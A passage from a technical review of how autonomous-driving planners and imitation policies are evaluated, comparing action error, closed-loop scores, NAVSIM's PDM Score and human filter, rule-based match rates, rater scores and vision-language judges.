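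There are three reasons to be careful with these figures. Aich and colleagues optimised the weights $\beta_t$, but the simpler measures had no such tuning. An imitator that is confidently wrong, for example one that has never learned to brake for a hazard, may show no uncertainty at the moment that matters. Dropout also made some of the 82 versions much worse, so they probably cover a wider range of quality than a developer would normally choose between, and separating good models from damaged ones is easier than ranking several good ones.

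Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with small real vehicles. In indoor tests with traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing the vehicle's path, action error weighted by uncertainty had the highest correlation with all five measures of driving. Outdoors, on a pedestrian plaza with uneven ground, it best predicted the success rate, but plain action error better predicted the Driving Score. Weighting by uncertainty is therefore promising, but it does not always improve on plain action error.

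### Why results differ within and across model families

The strongest evidence in favour of open-loop error comes from Waymo. In *Scaling laws of motion forecasting and planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained models of a single design with different amounts of data and computing power. As Wang and colleagues summarise the results, both the open-loop loss and the closed-loop failure rate followed a power law. For the failure rate $\eta$ and the amount of computation $C$,

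$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{\,b} + K,$$

where $b$ is negative and $K$ is a level of failure that more computation does not remove. If $b$ were −0.3, for example, ten times as much computation would halve the failures above that level. Since the loss falls in the same way, a developer who scales up such a model can expect a lower loss to mean fewer failures. Wang and colleagues add that the relationship breaks down between different architectures.

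A simple model shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that a policy's failure rate is its error $E$ multiplied by a factor $k$, the number of failures per unit of error. The factor is large if the errors fall in critical moments, push the car consistently to one side, or take it into states from which it cannot recover. If $E$ and $k$ vary independently from one policy to another, the correlation between the logarithms of the error and the failure rate is

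$$\frac{s_E}{\sqrt{s_E^2+s_k^2}},$$

where $s_E$ and $s_k$ are the standard deviations of $\log E$ and $\log k$. If errors vary twice as much as $k$ on this scale, the correlation is 0.89. If they vary half as much, it is 0.45.

When a developer scales up one design, the inputs, output type and training data mix stay the same, so $k$ probably changes little, but the error can change a great deal between the smallest and largest models. By contrast, competing models at the top of a leaderboard have similar errors but different sensors, outputs and controllers.

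Shah and colleagues' results show that $k$ can vary between imitators that have identical networks and differ only in their training scenarios. In the experiment with the autopilot driving straight, dividing the share of mismatched outcomes by the L1 loss gives between 5.6 and 6.3 percentage points per 0.01 of loss for the three methods that used the properties, and 9.3 for uniform sampling. What counts as a "family" therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

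Changing the training procedure can have a similar effect. In one *Lao Siji* experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a model for longer on human recordings. It had the smallest displacement error in its group of variants but added the most failures in which the car was at fault, although the change in its overall score was within the noise. The Waymo result therefore supports using loss to predict the effect of more data and computation, but it doesn't show that other ways of lowering the loss, such as longer training on the same recordings, will also improve driving.

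### The practical case for action error

Action error is quick to measure and gives the same result each time. A closed-loop test in CARLA can take hours for each model, and the result varies between runs. This difference matters during training, when a developer may want to check the policy hundreds of times.

Action error also extracts more information from each recording. Five hundred drives of 450 steps provide 225,000 errors but only 500 outcomes. Neighbouring errors are strongly correlated, so the real advantage is smaller than 450 to 1. Even so, a small improvement across many situations can show up in the average error long before it changes enough outcomes to notice. Each error is also tied to a specific time and control, so the developer can look up where the imitator steered too little or braked too late, whereas an outcome mismatch shows only that something in the drive changed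 the result.

Action error also doesn't require anyone to choose rules or thresholds. If the imitator follows the expert's path but wobbles slightly and constantly, action error will register the wobble even if no one wrote a property about wobbling.

The most important advantage of action error may be that it does not need a simulator. An evaluator can calculate it from real camera images recorded on real roads. Simulators have faults, and a policy that fails in one might drive well on real roads. Gao and colleagues also showed how much a closed-loop score can depend on software outside the learned policy. Their model scored 0.91 when hand-written rules controlled its speed and 0.79 when its plans went straight to the simulator's controller. Removing the rule about the car in front increased at-fault front collisions from 15 scenes to 76, with no change to the network. Action error would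 have been identical in all these tests, which makes it useful for measuring the network alone but seriously incomplete as a guide to how often the car will crash.

These strengths make action error useful for tracking one model through training or checking whether more data of the same kind is helping. Before relying on it, a developer can run a few checkpoints in closed loop and see whether the results rank them in the same order as action error does. Action error is a poor basis for choosing between policies with different designs or training scenarios, especially when their errors are close.

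*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey, recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence of driving quality. In another survey, Guan and colleagues similarly recommend basing claims about a driving model on at least one test with real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. Both surveys address how well a policy drives, not whether it drives like its expert.

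## When the expert breaks the rule

Fidelity and quality require the same behaviour as long as the expert follows a rule. When the expert breaks it, an imitator can't both match the expert and comply with the rule.

### Four cells for one property

For a single property, every scenario falls into one of four cells. In the counts below, S means satisfied and B means broken, and the expert's letter comes first.

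| | Imitator satisfies it | Imitator breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert satisfies it** | $n_{SS}$ | $n_{SB}$ |
| **Expert breaks it** | $n_{BS}$ | $n_{BB}$ |

With $N$ scenarios in total, the match rate and a simple rule score are

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{n_{SS}+n_{BB}}{N}, \qquad \text{rule score} = \frac{n_{SS}+n_{BS}}{N}.$$

The two measures treat the top row identically and the bottom row in opposite ways. Subtracting one from the other gives

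$$\text{rule score} - \text{match rate} = \frac{n_{BS}-n_{BB}}{N},$$

so the gap can never exceed the share of scenarios in which the expert breaks the rule. If the expert collides in 1% of scenarios, the two measures differ by at most one percentage point for any imitator.

The expert in the human-derived test set of Shah and colleagues collides in 174 of 500 drives, which leaves much more room for disagreement. Consider three hypothetical imitators of that expert:

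| Imitator | Expert's collisions it repeats | Collisions of its own | Match rate | Rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never collides | 0 | 0 | 65.2% | 100% |
| Rough copy | 80 | 30 | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| Close copy | 150 | 20 | 91.2% | 66.0% |

An imitator that avoids every collision gets the best rule score, but it has a lower match rate than any imitator that repeats more of the expert's collisions than it adds of its own. This is true however rare collisions are.

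In the published results, the specification-guided imitator matched the expert's whole outcome in 76.2% of these drives, so its collision result matched the expert's at least that often. It collided in at least 112 drives, so its rule score for collisions is at most about 78%. A car that never collided would score more than 20 points higher on the rule but at least 11 points lower on matching the expert.

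### NAVSIM's human filter

A driver sometimes has a good reason to break a rule, such as briefly entering the oncoming lane to pass a parked van. The original PDM Score penalised a planner for this even when the human driver had done the same, as *SafeDrive* (2026) points out. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) therefore built a filter into NAVSIM's extended PDM Score. For each component $m$, such as staying on the drivable area, *DriveVLA-M0* gives it as

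$$\text{filter}_m(\text{agent},\text{human}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(\text{human})=0\\ m(\text{agent}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The filter covers every component except extended comfort, which compares successive plans. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter removes individual penalties but keeps the scenario in the test, and it doesn't apply to the synthetic scenes in the benchmark's second stage.

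For a pass-or-fail rule, the filter changes only the cell in which both drivers break it:

| Expert | Imitator | Outcome match | Rule score | Filtered rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| satisfies | satisfies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| satisfies | breaks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| breaks | satisfies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| breaks | breaks | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The filtered score is therefore $1-n_{SB}/N$, and an imitator loses points only for violations that the expert avoided. In the collision example, the imitator that never collides scores 100%, the rough copy 94% and the close copy 96%, even though the close copy crashes in 170 of 500 drives. A high filtered score is not evidence that a policy drives safely or that it drives like its expert.

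The filter also doesn't account for why each driver broke the rule. If the human crosses the centre line to pass a parked van, a planner that wanders across it in the same scene gets the same exemption. The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, applies the filter only when the human's score is zero to within a tiny numerical tolerance. Oddly, a human who scores zero for a serious violation then gets 1, while one who scores 0.5 for a minor wrong-way violation keeps the 0.5.

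An error in the original filter code also affected published scores. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists its model's score as 86.4 with the original code and 89.9 with the corrected code. This 3.5-point difference is almost six times the model's lead over the next best model in the corrected results, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

### How human driving scores

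On the original PDM Score, human driving gets 94.8 out of 100. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, list the components for the human, for their own model DrivoR and for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that knows the true positions of other road users:

| | Human | DrivoR, with extra training data | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.1 | 94.6 |
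| Drivable area | 100 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100 | 86.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 91.6 | 99.9 |
| **PDM Score** | **94.8** | **94.6** | **89.1** |

Nearly all the points the human loses are for progress. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 12, so the human's progress score of 87.5 lowers the total by $12.5\times5/12\approx5.2$ points, the difference between 94.8 and 100. DrivoR's total almost equals the human's because it covers more distance. This adds about 1.7 points, nearly offsetting its worse results on collisions, road departures and time to collision. Someone choosing a car to ride in might not accept worse safety in exchange for more progress.

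The human scores perfectly on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, so the bottom row of the two-by-two table is empty for these rules, and a planner passes them exactly when it matches the human.

Scores for human driving on the extended version depend heavily on the software and traffic model. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, replayed human driving in 12,146 scenes and got a low score of 74.0, which they traced to a numerical fault. NAVSIM calculates the speeds needed to follow a path before scoring it. With one combination of software libraries, this calculation returned impossible values and sent nearly every simulated car kilometres off the road.

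The same thing happened to the human's recorded path, so the filter turned the planners' failures on the drivable area, driving direction and lane keeping into passes in almost every scene. A test policy called Ignore-All, which drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users, scored 79.6, more than the human. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human scored 88.9 and Ignore-All scored 13.3. With the fault present and the filter off, both scored zero, which would have made the problem obvious.

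The same human drives scored 88.9 in simulated traffic that reacts to the car and 98.0 in recorded traffic, probably because a replayed driver can't respond when the traffic around it changes. In a separate set of 450 difficult scenes, with libraries that did not trigger the fault, the human scored 98.8.

Wei and colleagues don't recommend removing the filter, because without it both human driving and PDM-Closed can score zero in scenes with a lot of interaction. They recommend publishing how often the filter turns a failure into a pass, and testing a policy that cannot see traffic. They could not determine how many published scores the fault affected, because researchers rarely report which numerical libraries they used.

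### Rules tied to the human recording

The filter uses human recordings to excuse a planner's violations. A recording can also count against a planner if a rule requires the planner to stay close to the human's path. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for a controller that plans its own route through traffic. Ten times a second, the controller chooses a path for the next three seconds, penalizing safety violations much more heavily than discomfort or delay. It uses the human recording only as a weak guide.

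The researchers ran the controller in 150 complex scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each lasting about 19 seconds, with simulated traffic that reacted to it. They then replayed the human's recorded drive in the same scenarios. For each of 25 rules, they calculated compliance as the percentage of time steps without a violation.

Two of the rules compare the car with the log, the record of the human's drive. Path tracking requires the car to stay within 2.4 metres of the human's position at the same moment. Route adherence allows 4 metres but also limits the difference in heading. Sixteen rules on safety and traffic law, such as avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights, don't use the log. The other seven mostly concern smoothness.

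| Rules | Controller minus human, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 safety and traffic rules, independent of the log | −0.04 | −1.07 to +0.52 |
| 7 other rules, mostly about smoothness | −0.75 | |
| 2 rules tied to the log | −10.1 | −14.0 to −6.6 |

The human's score on the log-tied rules is 100% by definition, because a replayed drive never deviates from itself. Hajieghrary and colleagues use this to split the difference between the human's total score $C(\pi_\star)$ and a planner's total $C(\pi)$. With $w_r$ for the weight of rule $r$ and $c_r$ for compliance with it,

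$$C(\pi_\star)-C(\pi) = \underbrace{\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{log-tied}} w_r\,\big(100-c_r(\pi)\big)}_{\text{imitation premium}} + \sum_{r\,\in\,\text{independent}} w_r\,\big(c_r(\pi_\star)-c_r(\pi)\big).$$

The imitation premium is the number of points a planner loses for driving somewhere other than where the human drove. It is never negative, so a planner that drives better than the human can still get a lower total. With equal weights, the premium here is $2\times10.1/25\approx0.81$ points out of a total difference of 1.04. If we ignore differences of half a point or less, the controller scores lower than the human in 44 scenarios and higher in 32 on the full set of rules. On the sixteen independent rules alone, it scores lower in 30 and higher in 34.

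They also prove that a total containing log-tied rules cannot identify driving quality. Their example is again an empty two-lane road, where one policy repeats the human's drive and another makes the same movements in the other lane. Both get the same result on every rule about safety, law and comfort, but only the policy in the human's lane passes path tracking. The total therefore differs between two policies of equal quality. In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with training, noting that a path close to the human's can still end in a collision, while one farther away can be valid.

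By this reasoning, outcome matching doesn't identify quality either, because the result depends on what the expert did. But it would treat the two policies on the empty road alike, and it penalises good driving only when the expert breaks a property. NAVSIM's extended score also depends on the log, because the filter can change a planner's score when only the human's drive changes.

### What the average of −0.04 leaves out

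The near-zero average combines gains and losses on rules of very different importance. The controller complied less often than the human with the rules against driving onto non-traversable surfaces (by 2.9 points), speeding (2.3), leaving the drivable surface (2.1) and entering bike lanes (1.0). It complied more often with the rules on following distance (by 2.6 points) and side clearance (1.9). Few passengers would accept more driving off the road in exchange for a longer following distance. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge these losses and say the result does not establish equal performance on every rule.

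Some of the gains may also come from the comparison itself, because the controller can slow down when a simulated car behaves differently from the recorded one, and the replayed human can't. The researchers concede that this may explain the better following distances.

The three largest losses were concentrated in scenarios where the controller strayed far from the human's path. They averaged 4.8 points in the half of scenarios where it diverged most and zero in the other half. Distance from the human's path was therefore a useful warning of worse driving in this experiment. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that log-tied rules measure something other than quality but doesn't rule out that they could help predict it.

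The independent rules have problems too. The human complied with the side-clearance rule only 55% of the time and the following-distance rule 86%. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute these scores largely to dividing violations by all time steps, including those when a rule does not apply, but including those steps can only raise a compliance score. Strict thresholds are a more likely cause. The side-clearance rule requires 1.25 metres, and the following-distance rule requires a gap of at least 2.5 seconds behind the car in front.

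Two simpler planners showed the same general pattern, losing 67.0 and 32.1 points on the log-tied rules but only about 2 points on the independent ones. All the tests used the same set of rules and the same traffic model, so the size of the premium could be quite different with others.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Hajieghrary and colleagues want to judge how well a planner drives, so they recommend reporting its resemblance to the human separately. An instructor who wants a model of a student driver cares most about that resemblance. For Shah and colleagues, who want to copy the student's mistakes, the imitator that never collides has failed in all 174 of the drives that matter most, despite its perfect rule score. The filtered score is even less useful here, because it is perfect whenever the student breaks the rule, whatever the imitator does.

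The most informative figures for a driver model are the share of the expert's violations that it repeats, $n_{BB}/(n_{BS}+n_{BB})$, and the share of the expert's compliant drives in which it adds a violation, $n_{SB}/(n_{SS}+n_{SB})$. Position-based rules such as path tracking are a weaker test, because a model could stay within 2.4 metres of the student throughout and still hit a car that the student narrowly missed.

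Simulated traffic needs realistic mistakes, but it usually doesn't need to reproduce the mistakes of a particular person at a particular moment. Its builders should correct the labelling errors in the human data, then check that violations occur about as often, and in the same circumstances, as they do in that data. A rule score would favour traffic that never breaks the rules. Ordinary driving also has to be realistic, and Cornelisse objects that Waymo's score for simulated traffic gives it too little weight because failures dominate the score.

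A planner that will carry passengers needs a rule score, with collisions counted in full even if the human also crashed. Developers can publish the score with and without the filter for rules that drivers sometimes have good reason to break. Comparing the planner with a human still helps find faults. When the human complied and the planner did not, the human's drive usually shows that compliance was possible, so engineers should examine those scenarios first. When both broke the rule, someone needs to check whether the violation was necessary, the rule is too strict, or the software made the same error for both.

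## What specifications miss, and what happens when they become targets

A specification covers only the requirements someone thought to write down, and each requirement reduces a drive to a pass or a fail. A policy can therefore pass and still drive badly, and training it to pass may make this problem worse. Most of the evidence concerns rule scores, but match rates depend on the same kind of pass-or-fail verdict and share many of the weaknesses.

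### Wrong-way driving with the same score

The original PDM Score gives no weight to driving direction. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans for NAVSIM scenes. One plan in each pair followed the centre line of the route. The other had the same speeds but ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side, partly against the direction of traffic. They kept only pairs in which both plans avoided at-fault collisions, stayed within the drivable area, made almost equal progress and had identical results for time to collision and comfort.

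In the 42 remaining pairs, the wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the lane's direction, but the mean PDM Scores differed by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference had to be tiny because the plans in each pair matched on everything the score measures, but the experiment shows that such pairs exist in real street scenes.

NAVSIM already calculates a direction score, so this gap is easy to close. Adding direction to the weighted average separates the pairs by 0.157 with a weight of 2 and by 0.278 with a weight of 5. Multiplying the whole score by the direction score, as the extended PDM Score does, separates them by 0.797, so how a rule enters the total matters a lot.

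The direction check is also too lenient on some wrong-way driving. It measures how far a car travels the wrong way within about one second, and gives full marks below 2 metres and half marks below 6. A car going the wrong way at 1.5 metres per second therefore gets full marks, and 11 of the 42 wrong-way plans got at least half marks.

Outcome matching has the same weakness when direction is not one of the properties.

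### Traffic signs

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) looked for a larger omission. They added 34 traffic signs to a driving simulator, each with a program that detects violations, and designed scenarios in which obeying the sign requires a decision. In the forbidden-road scenarios, for example, the shortest route to the destination is illegal and a longer one is legal. At some junctions, a convoy on the main road arrives at the same time as the car. A planner succeeds if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

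Eight standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, which is unsurprising because they had no explicit access to the rules. Their ranking is more informative. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest Driving Score of the eight and reached its destination most often, but had the lowest success rate once obeying signs counted toward success.

Across these eight planners and a ninth that the researchers trained to obey signs, the Spearman correlation between Driving Score and success was −0.20. However, four of the nine are randomised versions of one car-following rule and had almost identical results. Without those four, the correlation is +0.30. The negative correlation is therefore not good evidence that planners with better Driving Scores comply less, but Driving Score was clearly a poor substitute for checking whether planners obeyed the signs.

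Collision rate was a better guide. Planners that collided less succeeded more often (correlation −0.93, or about −0.46 without the four similar planners). For signs that restrict the route, the correlation was only +0.07. This makes sense because ignoring a priority sign often leads to a crash, while driving down a forbidden street usually does not. The routing result is weak evidence, though, because six of the nine planners never succeeded with those signs.

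### Differences between plans that pass

A rule can cover the right behaviour and still miss large differences in it. Almost no plan fails NAVSIM's comfort check. Zhu and colleagues found that one of its six tests is impossible to fail, because the simulated car's lateral acceleration is always zero. For human driving and two versions of the planner DiffusionDrive, even the measurement closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit.

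The second version of DiffusionDrive chooses from 800 candidate plans. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDM Score, about 147 on average. Peak lateral acceleration among the tied plans ranged from about 1 to 6.3 m/s², so a gentle plan and a violent one could receive the same score.

Replacing pass or fail with a sliding scale may not fix this. Zhu and colleagues tried three such scales for comfort, and on each, the second version of DiffusionDrive kept 65% to 98% of its lead over the first, even though its plans zigzag much more.

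The scales made little difference partly because NAVSIM grades the car's motion rather than the plan itself. A simulated controller produces that motion by following the plan, and much of the zigzag disappears in the process. When the researchers smoothed the plans directly, removing at least 70% of the variation in heading changes, the average score changed by less than 0.01. Grading the motion is reasonable because passengers feel it, but it makes the score depend on the controller as well as the planner.

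### Faults that affect both drivers

A fault in the simulator can make both drivers' verdicts wrong in the same way. The NAVSIM audit by Wei and colleagues, which exposed the numerical fault described earlier, tested a minimal requirement for a driving score: policies that receive no information about other road users should not beat those that do. Besides Ignore-All, the researchers tested a second blind policy, which follows the route on a map. They calculated the extended PDM Score with the fault present and again with a method that avoids it:

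| Policy | With the fault | Without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Blind, but follows the route | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human replay | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

In one case, the faulty calculation gave a starting speed of −491 metres per second for a car travelling forward at about 12.5. For Ignore-All, NAVSIM's human filter turned the resulting failures into passes in more than 99.9% of drivable-area checks but in fewer than 3% of collision checks, since a car kilometres from the road rarely encounters other road users. Reweighting the filtered components would not have helped, because no weighting put PDM-Closed more than 0.17 points ahead of Ignore-All.

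When the calculation was corrected and the filter left on, Ignore-All again ranked last on a set of 450 scenes. The problem therefore started with the numerical fault, and the filter spread it. Wei and colleagues showed this for only one software setup.

Outcome matching would have been vulnerable even without a filter. Because both simulated cars left the road, the human replay and Ignore-All would have matched at least 99.9% of the time on drivable area, direction and lane keeping, even though Ignore-All could not see traffic. The full table of outcomes would have revealed the problem by showing a human driver leaving the road nearly every time.

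### Training on the score

Developers increasingly use rule scores for training as well as testing. They first train a model to imitate human driving, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out plans and becomes more likely to produce those that score higher. Zhu and colleagues compared released models before and after this second stage. The table gives open-loop results on NAVSIM, then closed-loop PDM Scores for two ways of carrying out the plans.

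| Model | PDM Score | Driving direction | Closed loop, tracking | Closed loop, playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

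The original PDM Score measures neither driving-direction compliance nor lane keeping. Both ReCogDrive models improved on the score while their driving-direction compliance fell slightly, by 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points. Lane keeping fell further in the smaller model, from 0.860 to 0.802. Qwen-Drive's change in driving-direction compliance could be due to chance.

NoRD is a counterexample, since its score and direction compliance both improved. It started with a much lower score, so it had more basic errors to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of human driving trajectories, which may prevent strange plans, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

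NoRD's results also show how a component score can mislead. Its progress score rose by 0.091 even though its plans became slower and shorter. NAVSIM sets progress to zero when a plan leaves the road or causes a serious collision, and the share of plans that avoided both rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among those plans, progress hardly changed.

A similar problem appeared in nuPlan's closed-loop tests. Reinforcement learning raised the Plan-R1 planner's overall score in replayed traffic from 0.855 to 0.889. Its average peak longitudinal jerk also rose by 18%, but nearly every drive still passed the comfort check.

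### When the gain depends on the controller

The last two columns of the table come from 288 scenes, selected because another planner had failed in them. Each model produced a new plan every half second for four seconds. With tracking, a controller steers a simulated car along the plan, while playback moves the car directly to its planned position. Everything else stayed the same, including the first plan in each scene.

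Reinforcement learning improved all four models with tracking but made three of them much worse with playback. With playback, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 after reinforcement learning, while with tracking it fell from 66 to 27.

Repeated replanning seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues ran only Qwen-Drive's first plan, switching between tracking and playback changed its score by just 0.005. In an earlier set of playback tests, 83% of the retrained model's plans predicted slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had predicted for the same moment, by 2.2 metres per second on average. In 249 of 287 scenes, the car finished more than 2 metres per second faster than it started. In one, it accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second and left the road.

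These results do not prove that reinforcement learning exploited the tracking controller. Playback is less realistic because it ignores the limits of a physical car, so a developer could reasonably care more about the tracking result. But a real car's controller will differ from NAVSIM's. A higher score is therefore evidence about the planner with a particular controller, and the developer needs to test the planner again with the controller the car will use.

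### Could a policy game its match rate?

Zhu and colleagues studied policies optimised for rule scores, so the effects of optimising for match rates can only be inferred. A rule score rewards the same verdicts in every scenario, whereas a match rate rewards whatever verdict the expert received, so a policy has to predict when the expert will crash, stop or speed. A policy that always drove uneventfully, for example, would match only 39% of the outcomes of Shah and colleagues' human-derived expert.

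That protection disappears if the expert almost never violates a property, because the match rate is then nearly equal to the rule score. In that case, training on the match rate would leave the same gaps as training on the rule score.

Even with a varied expert, a policy could match the expert's verdict with the wrong behaviour. Suppose the expert brakes abruptly when a car cuts in, which violates the property. An imitator that has learned to predict this violation could tap the brake at 0.41 for a single step before the other car arrives. In the simple car from the earlier examples, the tap slows the car by only 0.16 metres per second, but it also violates the property. A formula that ignores such brief spikes would rule out this trick, but not a longer, equally pointless brake.

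Match rates are also biased against unpredictable experts, as described earlier. Training an imitator to maximize a match rate would push it towards the expert's most common outcome in each kind of situation, so it would stop reproducing the expert's rare mistakes. A proper scoring rule would remove that incentive, but the imitator would still have an incentive to tap the brake.

Shah and colleagues avoid most of this risk because they use outcomes only to choose training scenarios, and a pointless tap on the brake would increase the network's training loss. A developer who trains on outcomes should keep some properties out of training and check them afterwards, along with the distance between the two drivers' paths.

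### Human ratings

One alternative to written rules is to ask people which plans are good. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WOD-E2E* for a Waymo dataset of 4,021 unusual situations, such as a flock of birds on the road. Applying a collision rule requires knowing where obstacles are and how they will move, which is difficult with a flock of birds. A rule against leaving the road can also penalise a car for swerving partly off it to avoid an accident.

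For each situation, trained raters choose three possible five-second trajectories and score them from 0 to 10. A trajectory loses 2 points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several problems occur together.

The Rater Feedback Score then compares a model's plan with the three rated trajectories after three and five seconds. Let $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ be the distances between the plan and a rated trajectory along and across the direction of travel, and let $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ be the tolerances. The plan receives

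$$s_{\text{rater}}\times 0.1^{\max(k-1,\,0)}, \qquad k=\max\left\{\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right\}.$$

At higher speeds, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. A plan within both tolerances gets the rater's full score. The metric takes the best result among the three trajectories, averages over the two times and sets a minimum score of 4. Suppose a plan follows a trajectory rated 10 but is 1.2 metres to one side at three seconds and within the tolerances at five. It scores $10\times0.1^{0.2}\approx6.3$ at three seconds and 10 at five, which average to about 8.2.

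Among 19 submissions to Waymo's leaderboard, this score and displacement error were only mildly related. WayNet had one of the smallest displacement errors but a lower rater score than most. HMVLM had a larger displacement error than many others, but its rater score of 7.74 was near the top.

The differences do not show which measure is right. To validate the rater score, Xu and colleagues checked whether it rose when they gave a model relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. It rose only from 7.14 to 7.39, and they did not test whether higher-scoring models drive better in closed loop.

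Another problem is that the minimum of 4 gives very different plans the same score. A plan gets 4 if it turns right when every rated trajectory turns left, if it exactly follows a trajectory rated 1, or if it is sensible but far from all three rated trajectories.

Ratings can also become targets. Poutine used the rater score as its reward during reinforcement learning and scored 7.99. AutoVLA used displacement error instead and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the rater score is the better reward for such situations, but the two models had different training data. Poutine's high score is not independent evidence of good driving, because it was trained to maximise that score.

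### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model can interpret images together with written instructions, so it could take the context of a manoeuvre into account. In Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, such a model decides which rules are relevant, and ordinary code then checks them. The model sees four frames, each with a camera image and a map view of the planned path. For each of seven rules, it answers "Useful" or "Questionable". In simplified form, the score is

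$$S=\frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m},$$

where $s_m$ is the score on rule $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $g_m$ is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it does not. In the full version, the rules on collisions, drivable area and direction multiply the total when they apply. In one example, a car moves into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone. The extended PDM Score penalises it heavily, while DriveJudge gives it full marks.

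To train and test the judge, Sun and colleagues collected human driving that scored badly on standard rules and asked reviewers whether it was reasonable. The reviewers labelled only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second clips as driving failures. This supports the complaint that fixed rules often penalise sensible driving, at least in the unusual situations where the rules give humans low scores.

The researchers then tested several measures in two ways. They calculated each measure's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random reasonable clip higher than a random unreasonable one. They also checked how often each measure gave the higher score to the trajectory people preferred, using 862 pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on both tests.

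| Measure | Reasonable or unreasonable (AUC) | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Extended PDM Score | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| Displacement error | not applicable | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic, a learned preference model | not tested | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 78.9% | 82.8% |

The first test cannot include displacement error because its clips show the same human driving that displacement error would use as its reference. In the second test, displacement error beat the rule score by 14 percentage points. Replacing distances with rules therefore does not automatically bring a metric closer to human judgement.

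DriveJudge still gets more than a fifth of the comparisons wrong in the first test. The researchers removed 304 pairs without a clear preference from the second test, so DriveJudge may be less accurate on harder cases than that result suggests. It also cannot account for anything its rules leave out. The dataset includes a car running a red light, but none of the seven rules covers traffic lights, and the model can only switch existing rules off.

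Sun and colleagues tested the judge only in open loop and have not used it as a training reward. Training a policy on its scores might create a new loophole, because the judge has the planned path as input when it selects which rules apply. The policy could learn to make an unnecessary lane departure look like a reasonable way around an obstacle.

DriveJudge has so far made little difference to how planners rank on ordinary NAVSIM scenes. All eight planners that Sun and colleagues tested scored higher on DriveJudge than on the extended PDM Score, but only two swapped places, and their DriveJudge scores differed by 0.001. Context matters more for judging individual unusual manoeuvres.

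### Why written rules are still useful

Anyone can read a written rule and look for what it misses. Zhu and colleagues could predict the problem with wrong-way driving because the formula gives direction a weight of zero. Finding a similar gap in a purely learned judge would require testing many examples. Written rules also make learned judges more accurate. A model that Sun and colleagues trained to score driving directly had an AUC of 68.7%, compared with 78.0% for the smaller version of DriveJudge, which uses rules.

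Separate verdicts also help developers diagnose failures. After training on drives that obeyed the signs, the ninth planner in Smirnova and colleagues' comparison raised its success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. Its Driving Score of 74.2 does not show how the remaining drives failed or where the violations occurred. The planner obeyed the sign but did not reach the destination in 24.7% of its 5,800 test drives, and it broke the sign's rule in only 3.4%, so most of its remaining failures are failures to complete the route. Crosswalks and roundabouts account for 36% of its violations, which tells engineers where to start on reducing them.

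The researchers also checked that the planner was using the signs. When they hid the meaning of each sign in 580 scenes, leaving only an anonymous object, the success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%.

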